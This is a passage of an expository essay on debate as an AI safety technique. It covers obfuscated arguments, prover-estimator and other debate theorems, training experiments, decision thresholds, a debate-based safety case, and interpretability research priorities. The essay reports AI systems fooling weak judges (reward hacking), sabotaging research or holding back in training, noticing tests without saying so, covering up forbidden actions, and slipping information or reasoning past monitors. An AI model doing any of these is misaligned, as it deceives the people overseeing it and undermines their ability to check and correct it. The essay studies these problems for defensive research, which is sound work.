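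Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who wants to call it prime can divide the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,024 ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. One of these claims is false and the other 1,023 are true. Both debaters know that one is false, but neither knows which.

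Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge. A sound argument passes every check, and this one passes a random check 1,023 times out of 1,024, so one successful check has a likelihood ratio of about 1.001 in favor of a sound argument. Even a hundred different steps that all turn out to be correct give a ratio of only

1,024 / 924 ≈ 1.1

The trick works without special numbers. To defend any false claim F, a debater can pick a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Repeating the trick on each assertion gives four assertions, one of which is false, and after ten rounds there are 1,024, still with only one false.

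Barnes and Christiano doubted that the example with factors would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. But as far as they could tell, someone could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics problem they were studying. The honest arguments didn't look very different from the obfuscated ones. Two of the honest arguments had already reached about 30 steps when less than half of each was written out, and judges often needed to be 99% sure of a single step to reach the right verdict.

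None of this contradicts the 2018 theorem, since debaters who can compute anything would factor the number. But this work showed that the theorem depended heavily on the assumption of unlimited computing power, which people had treated as a convenient simplification. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because the argument is not too large or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

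*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaces the unrealistic assumption. Under its rules, an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, which gives up the main attraction of the original idea.

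### The prover and the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, June 2025) gives Bob an easier job. He only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true, instead of finding the false one.

1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and splits her answer into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
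3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the new topic. Alice splits it and Bob gives new probabilities. If these don't fit his earlier number, Alice gains points when she predicted the direction of the error and loses points when she predicted the opposite.
5. After the last round a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the debaters compare Bob's probability with that verdict. Later rounds count for more points than earlier ones.

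Suppose Alice claims that the 600-digit number is prime and splits the possible factors into two ranges. Bob gives each range a 50% chance of containing no factor. Neither of them can make a better estimate, so Alice can't predict whether his numbers are too high or too low, and on average she gains almost nothing. But an honest Alice knows whether each of her subclaims is true. If Bob gives a true claim a low probability, he must either keep lying until the person catches him or change his numbers along the way, and she gains points either way.

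Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. First, an honest Alice with a suitable argument earns at least a certain reward, however clever Bob is. Second, for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who lowers her average reward in proportion to how often she answers wrongly, without needing much more computing power than she has. If training leads both to their best strategies, Alice will answer almost all questions correctly.

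A suitable argument must be *stable*, which means that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small.

Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most studies support it. She is wrong only if at least a quarter of the 60 (15 studies) are flawed. If each study has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that she is wrong is at most 4%, even if the flaws tend to occur together, so ρ is 4. Now suppose she gives a proof that needs all 60 of its steps. A 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 60% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 60.

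The rules need stability because Bob can be dishonest too. He could take 1% off each of the 60 steps and declare a good proof more likely wrong than right. Each lie would be so small that Alice could gain very little by pointing it out. If Alice has no stable argument, the rules reject her answer even when it is correct, which makes the method less useful, but the guarantee against dishonest provers still holds.

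The second guarantee is that a good Bob exists, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can find him. The proof builds him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. Bob also grows by a factor of eight with each additional subclaim, or about a billionfold for ten, so Alice may use only a few at a time.

The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability incorrectly. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and became coauthors of the corrected version in July 2026. Anyone who treated the theorem as certain during the previous year was slightly overconfident.

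### Why one theorem can matter a lot to one person and little to another

Barnes wrote in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary of the new protocol, that she was very impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had never doubted that people could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but she worried about how many honest arguments they would also have to ignore. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs all its steps, and she thought the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020.

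Geoffrey Irving, who coauthored the papers containing the 2018, 2023 and 2025 theorems, answered "I agree with this!" He added that later experiments on debate and similar methods had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Jacob Pfau, who worked with him at the UK AI Security Institute, was more hesitant. He suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had thought these arguments could make debate unsafe, and that those people had learned something important.

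Barnes and Pfau can both be right. A theorem of this kind is *conditional*, so a person's credence in the approach has two factors:

credence ≥ P(assumptions hold) × P(approach works, given that they hold)

The credence may be higher than the product because the approach might work even where the assumptions fail.

Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that most important questions have stable arguments, but only a 30% chance that any rules can defeat obfuscation if they do. Ben puts these chances at 15% and 80%. The theorem then raises the second estimate to 95% for both of them.

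| | Assumptions hold | Works, before the theorem | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 30% | 24% | 76% |
| Ben | 15% | 80% | 12% | 14% |

Ana's product rises by 52 percentage points and Ben's by two, although they agree on what the theorem proves. Proving more theorems from the same assumptions could not raise Ben's product above 15%.

The second factor stays below 100% partly because a proof may contain a mistake and partly because its conclusion may not be quite what people want. A debate can reach the correct verdict and still have other effects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes the 2023 protocol and shows that a debater can slant its statements too slightly to lose and still pass on information about something unrelated. Over many rounds, this can add up to a large amount of information. This is another case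 of Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem, since the rules test only whether the answer is right.

The first factor covers more than stability. One reader of the summary asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the guarantee depends on the two having similar knowledge and computing power. He and his colleagues had worked with that assumption for so many years that they failed to state it. Another reader asked about people who always find pleasant-sounding claims more probable. Irving called systematic bias a big issue, especially because many organizations plan to check AI-written safety research with methods like debate, and people like to believe that new safety schemes might work.

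### Training real models to debate

The theorem also relies on training to find the strategies it describes. Guan and Hou (2026) tested this with language models in *When Debate Fails*. They trained one copy of a small open model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, as the prover and another as the estimator. The two debated answers to reading-comprehension questions about passages of several thousand words, and larger AI models judged the debates in place of a human.

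Neither the estimator nor the prover improved reliably in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator learned after every round from the correct verdicts on the subclaims, and the prover learned after every fifth round from its rewards.

| What the theory needs | What Guan and Hou observed |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives good probabilities | Its accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend |
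| The prover's subclaims support its claim | They drifted away from the original claim |
| The prover learns to exploit the estimator's errors | It hardly changed, and its average reward stayed near zero or below |
| The final judge is reliable | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

In one sample debate, the estimator gave nearly every subclaim a probability of about 50%, even though its input included the passage. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

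Guan and Hou think there is a structural mismatch between what the rules reward and what this kind of training can learn, although they don't consider the protocol refuted. Their evidence for a structural problem is weak. By their own account, the small models and short debates probably contributed to the failure, and models that can't write coherent subclaims would fail under almost any rules. If this result had a 90% chance given that stronger models can learn the protocol, and a 98% chance given that they can't, it would lower a 50% credence that they can learn it to only 48%. The experiment also contained no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so it didn't test the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

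A simpler kind of debate has worked with stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to fool it, and its rewards rose while its answers got worse. Adding a critic, which wrote one critique of each solution, largely prevented this. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the true answers.

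However, Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favored long texts. They think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. So lying isn't always harder than refuting a lie, and whether it is may depend on details of the rules that no theorem covers.

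Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used people as judges in part of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study with 507 human participants. The judges chose between two statements about a little-known technology, then read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single adviser argue for one answer didn't help. This shows that debate can correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

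In these debates each side had three turns of about 100 words. An argument with a thousand steps doesn't fit into three such turns or a 150-word critique, so both experiments would probably have gone equally well whether or not obfuscation is a serious problem. Barnes had asked for a different kind of experiment, in which well-trained judges study the arguments closely, and the test is whether they get the right answer very reliably rather than whether they do significantly better than a baseline.

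### A theorem about what can't be improved

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. She loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and they continue with that subclaim.

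If Alice is wrong that most of the 90 studies support the drug, at least a quarter of the 60 she cites must be flawed, so a random pick finds a flawed one at least 25% of the time. If she had cited 50 out of 99 studies, a single flaw could overturn her majority, and Bob would object to the argument itself. When the debate goes through five levels like the first one, he catches a lie at least once in

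4^5 = 1,024

debates on average. Checking everything would mean judging 90^5 claims, or almost six billion.

These rules remove two weaknesses of the earlier theorem. Bob can now calculate his strategy, so nobody has to hope that training will find it. Honesty is also the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better if they can only use human judgment by asking for it. Under any such rules, five levels of a proof that needs all of its 60 steps would take on the order of 60^5 questions, or 778 million. A better protocol would have to use more information, such as how people arrive at their judgments, but the researchers doubt that anyone can read this the way a programmer reads code. They leave open the possibility of exploiting the limits on Alice's computing power.

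*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single AI that proves its answer to the judge. Li and colleagues say this method needs either a similar kind of robustness or a special algebraic structure in the judge's answers.

Barnes and Christiano concluded from watching people argue about physics that large arguments deserve trust only when random checks would expose their flaws. The October theorem, six years later, comes close to the same conclusion. The theorem is mildly bad news for Ben, who might have hoped that better rules would one day make stability unnecessary, because it proves that a large class of rules can't.

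### Are there enough stable arguments?

A conditional theorem makes evidence about its assumptions more valuable. Suppose a study raises someone's credence that the assumptions hold from 20% to 60%. If they think the approach has a 50% chance of working when the assumptions hold, their credence that the assumptions hold and the approach works rises from 10% to 30%. If a theorem has already raised that 50% to 95%, the same study raises the combined credence from 19% to 57%, almost twice the gain.

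Nobody has done such a study for debate. People can build a stable argument whenever they have enough independent pieces of evidence, by taking a vote among them, much as Meyerson's team did with the moves of their puzzle. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments could have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent evidence. But people may wrongly believe their evidence is independent, as in the example of the ten experts who learned from each other.

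Brown-Cohen and his coauthors mention the optimistic possibility that every important question that depends on a long chain of exact steps is mathematical, so a program like Lean can check the chain, and that the other questions have many separate pieces of evidence. Checking such chains has become more practical now that AI systems can write long Lean proofs. The hard cases would be chains in which every step matters and needs human judgment. Predicting how an AI system will behave after several more rounds of training might well require such a chain.

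Researchers could collect 100 questions that AI developers will need to answer, and have experts look for a stable argument for each. Ana would expect the experts to succeed with most of them, while Ben would expect them to succeed with only a few. If the experts found stable arguments for 70, Ben would have to raise his 15% estimate considerably. If they found 10, Ana would have to lower her 80% estimate, though by less, because an AI system might find arguments that the experts had missed.

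## Who has to prove what, and how should one act in the meantime?

Nobody has yet counted how many important questions have stable arguments, so Ana and Ben may keep disagreeing about debate for years. Funders and developers have to decide sooner what to pay for and what to rely on. People arguing about these decisions often say that the other side has the burden of proof, meaning that side should lose if the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

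### Systems that their designers can't break

Security engineers place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a system. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in 1998 that anyone, from a complete amateur to the best cryptographer, can create a cipher that they themselves can't break. If so, a designer's failure to break their own cipher is no evidence that it is strong, because they would fail whether it was strong or weak (a likelihood ratio of 1). Cryptographers therefore wait to trust a cipher until many other people have attacked it for years, and HAWK shows that even this may not be enough.

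Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that AI developers need the same "security mindset". He contrasted it with "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and adding a defense against each one. An ordinarily paranoid engineer who worries that thieves will steal a website's file of passwords might encrypt the file. An engineer with a security mindset would have the website store only scrambled versions of the passwords that are very hard to reverse. The second engineer can explain briefly, and with few assumptions, why a theft would do much less harm. Yudkowsky wants arguments like that for advanced AI, because a very capable system may search through possibilities its designers never imagined, much as an attacker would.

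This is a sensible rule for deciding which AI systems to switch on. As a rule for research, it would stop every approach at the start, since no approach begins with such an argument. It is also little help in judging how likely an approach is to work. In a young field, as we saw, the absence of a proof might lower that probability only from 25% to 24%.

### Research that someone calls hopeless

In late 2021 Yudkowsky described alignment research, with a few exceptions, as pointless or predictable. An alignment researcher replied angrily on a forum that the burden of proof was on Yudkowsky. The dispute mainly concerned *prosaic alignment*, which tries to align AI built with today's machine learning methods. According to the researcher, people in this area usually explained how their work might lead to success, while the pessimists dismissed it without offering anything that would help improve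 it. Some newcomers had concluded that they needed to master mathematical logic to contribute. The researcher also saw a double standard, because everyone on the forum understood how hard it would be to prove human-level AI impossible, but many accepted confident claims that prosaic alignment was hopeless.

The critic was right about the logic. An approach is infeasible only if every version of it fails, and nobody had shown that. But several readers answered that Yudkowsky hadn't called prosaic alignment impossible. He expected that people wouldn't manage it in time, and that forecast doesn't require a proof about every design.

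Two readers offered comparisons that don't help much, because we already know that nobody can build a bridge to the Moon and that exercise usually builds muscle. The first compared the research to building such a bridge. Stronger metals would allow a taller tower, which looks like progress, but no metal is strong enough because the Moon moves relative to the Earth. The second compared the pessimists to someone who has worked out from theory that exercise can't build their muscles, and suggested a month at the gym before giving up.

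MIRI's side also pointed out that MIRI employed one of the researchers the critic had called promising and helped to pay another. It considered the field's work far from sufficient but not worthless, whereas the critic had understood Yudkowsky to mean that the work had no value. The critic later apologized for the tone of the complaint but stood by some of the concerns behind it.

### What courts use the burden of proof for

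A court has to reach a verdict even if the evidence is inconclusive, so it needs a rule for that case. When a jury acquits someone, it doesn't have to believe that the person is probably innocent. The standard of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read this as saying that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt *p* satisfies

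p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10

which means that *p* must be above 10/11, or about 91%.

We can treat feasibility the same way. Nobody has a burden of proof for a belief, since a credence should follow the evidence, whether that leads to 10% or 60%. Only decisions need a threshold, and the threshold depends on the decision. Yudkowsky could then be right that nobody should rely on an approach without a very strong argument, and the critic could also be right that nobody should abandon it without one.

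A difficulty with this view is that credences about feasibility depend heavily on judgment. A company that wants to release a product can easily find reasons to raise its credence from 97% to 99%. Requiring the developer to show that its product is safe makes it produce evidence that outsiders can examine, and the developer is usually best placed to do this because it has the model. People who prefer thresholds can accept this requirement as a way to gather evidence, as long as nobody treats missing evidence as proof of danger. They also need someone other than the developer to judge whether the credence is high enough.

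### Two decisions and two thresholds

Suppose a research project costs 1 and returns 20 if the approach works. With a credence of *p*, the expected return is 20*p*, so the project is worth funding if

20p > 1, or p > 5%

Relying on the finished method to control a dangerous system is a different decision. Suppose this brings a gain of 1 if the method holds and a loss of 99 if it fails. It is worth doing only if

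p × 1 > (1 − p) × 99, or p > 99%

If Ana gives the approach a 60% chance of working and Ben gives it 10%, they both want to fund the research, and neither wants to rely on the method. Their disagreement doesn't affect either decision. Similarly, Yudkowsky expected Christiano's scheme to fail but still advised funding him generously.

The 99% figure assumes that the developer loses nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that waiting leaves a 20% chance that somebody else's AI causes the same loss of 99, and that using this system now would prevent it. Waiting is then worth −0.2 × 99 = −19.8, and the threshold falls:

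p − 99(1 − p) > −19.8, or p > 79.2%

Ana and Ben still agree not to rely on the method, but someone 85% confident in it would now go ahead. Developers have an interest in believing that their competitors are dangerous, and each can use this argument about the others. An outside judge should therefore check the 20% figure as carefully as the developer's confidence in the method.

### What Ana and Ben would still argue about

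Ana and Ben would divide a budget very differently. Suppose they have $10 million for two approaches, the disputed one and another that both think has a 30% chance of working. Suppose also that extra money brings diminishing returns, so that four times as much money produces only twice the results. If *x* million goes to the disputed approach, the expected results are proportional to

p√x + 0.3√(10 − x)

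This is largest when x / (10 − x) = (p / 0.3)². Ana and Ben would both fund the disputed approach, but Ana, at 60%, would give it $8 million, and Ben, at 10%, would give it $1 million.

People may also divide a budget differently because they expect to learn different amounts from the same work. In the 2021 exchange, a machine learning researcher denied that MIRI was against experiments as such. He thought MIRI's people would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than he would, and would therefore spend more time thinking and less testing. For example, he had guessed that larger models would do worse than smaller ones on data unlike their training data, and he learned something when he turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky replied that the result had no clear bearing either way on the problem he was worried about.

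Ana and Ben also disagree about when to stop. Suppose each year of research costs 1. If the approach can work, each year has a 25% chance of success, and success is worth 80, so a year of research is worth 0.25 × 80 = 20. The threshold is therefore still 1/20, or 5%. Each year without success multiplies the odds that the approach can work by 0.75. Ben's credence drops below 5% after three such years, and Ana's after twelve. They would agree to continue for the first three years and disagree for the next nine, although neither had made a mistake or heard a new argument.

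They can shorten that argument by agreeing beforehand on intermediate results that would count for or against continuing. Researchers at Google DeepMind follow a rule of this kind, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) they recommend setting a time limit on open-ended exploration, then testing the results on a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. They also try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail. Christiano's expectation that ARC could learn within 6 to 12 months that its plan has failed serves a similar purpose.

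### A safety case with blank boxes

A developer who wants to rely on a method can write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. If much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, researchers can still sketch the argument and show where the evidence would go. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is an example.

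They imagine an AI agent, somewhat more capable than people, that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by inventing results. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take a person one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center. They have trained the agent through debate, and they continue to train it while they use it. To show that this is safe, they would have to defend four claims:

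1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. That many errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

All four claims have to be true, so to be 99% sure of the whole argument, a developer would need about 99.75% confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. They draw the argument as a diagram with a box for each piece of evidence and leave some boxes empty.

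| What the case still needs | What could otherwise go wrong | Research that might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the agent isn't holding back in training | It avoids a winning argument so that training won't reinforce it | Predict how much reward it is giving up; keep training its opponent and see whether its own reward falls; study its internal workings |
| Evidence that the human judges have no large systematic bias | Debaters learn to exploit the bias | Hold trial debates on questions with known answers; give judges better tools; bar claims that people judge badly |
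| Evidence that small errors don't change the outcome | The method gives no answer to many important questions | Find rules that don't need stability, or ways to make unstable arguments stable |
| A proof that obfuscated arguments don't win | The agent wins with false answers that nobody can refute | Design new debate rules |

Buhl and colleagues also admit it is "mostly a hunch" that holding back is the main reason training might stop short of the best strategies, and they leave the box for that evidence blank as well. Even the evidence they do propose is open to objection. For example, judges who do well on mathematics may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check.

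A sketch like this reduces the need for a general argument about the burden of proof. The developer has to fill each box, and a skeptic who calls debate hopeless can say which box will stay empty and why. Others can also see what later results change. When the sketch came out, its authors expected new debate rules to deal with obfuscated arguments, and Brown-Cohen and his coauthors soon published a theorem about those rules. The sketch also left open the possibility that other rules wouldn't need stability. Li and colleagues' October 2026 theorem excludes much of that possibility, so the third gap now matters more.

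The fourth claim offers another way to meet the threshold. For a gain of *G* and a loss of *L*, the threshold is L / (G + L). Buhl and colleagues limit the loss by isolating the agent, resetting its data center and keeping it away from any decision where a single error would be catastrophic. With a gain of 1, if such precautions reduced the loss from 99 to 4, the threshold would fall from 99% to 80%. If they reduced the loss to 1, the threshold would be 50%. Ana would then be willing to rely on the method and Ben would not, so making a decision safer can create a practical disagreement that didn't exist before.

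A developer can also add a second argument. If two separate arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, and either would be enough, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining debate with tests of the system's behavior and with evidence from inside the model. The 99% is correct only if the two arguments don't fail for the same reason, such as the model behaving well because it recognizes the tests.

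### Anthropic revises a bet

Evidence from inside the model comes from *interpretability*, the study of how neural networks work internally. Anthropic made an ambitious bet on it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him researchers were on the right track.

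On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities over the past year (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic research on how models think and generalize.

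One reason is that people may become less able to monitor AI by reading what it writes. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Ana and Ben's dispute about the monitor also depended on this point, and these findings favor Ben. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out why. Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain.

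Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what the model was doing. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but didn't mention it. However, training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, tools that look inside the model are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

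Other researchers think full understanding has become more realistic. Many in the field had given up on studying individual neurons because a neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one image model, for example, the same neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main examples, including one he had helped discover.

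Cammarata retrained the old image model with ordinary design improvements, and nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. For a modern language model, he estimates that about 90% of the units he examined have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. He calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

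Other work gives this view some support. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will activate, but Cammarata is a coauthor, so this is not an independent check. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide a better check in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Both worked at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship program, and they published ten days before Lindsey's announcement. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but a given text normally involves only one of them.

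Even if Cammarata is right, we could know what each neuron does without knowing why a model acted as it did. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. A monitor can be useful if it notices most signs of trouble, but anyone who wants to guarantee that a model contains no dangerous mechanism also has to examine the unexplained 2–4% of neurons.

Anthropic's change is only weak evidence that full understanding is unachievable. Suppose a team gives full understanding and near-term monitoring each a 30% chance of success. By the earlier formula, it divides its budget equally between them. If the chance for monitoring then rises to 60%, the share for full understanding falls from a half to a fifth, although the team's opinion of it hasn't changed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering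 a year earlier, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The two teams follow each other's work, so their decisions shouldn't count as two independent judgments.

Others are still interested in the more ambitious goal. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

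Comparing translated descriptions with descriptions of individual neurons could show whether Anthropic should change its priorities again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. AI agents had to find what was wrong with each model, and those that could read the translated descriptions did better than those that couldn't. Researchers could set other agents the same task using descriptions of individual neurons instead. If those agents found problems that the agents with translations had missed, Anthropic would have a reason to put more of its budget back into full understanding, even on a schedule of 6 to 18 months.
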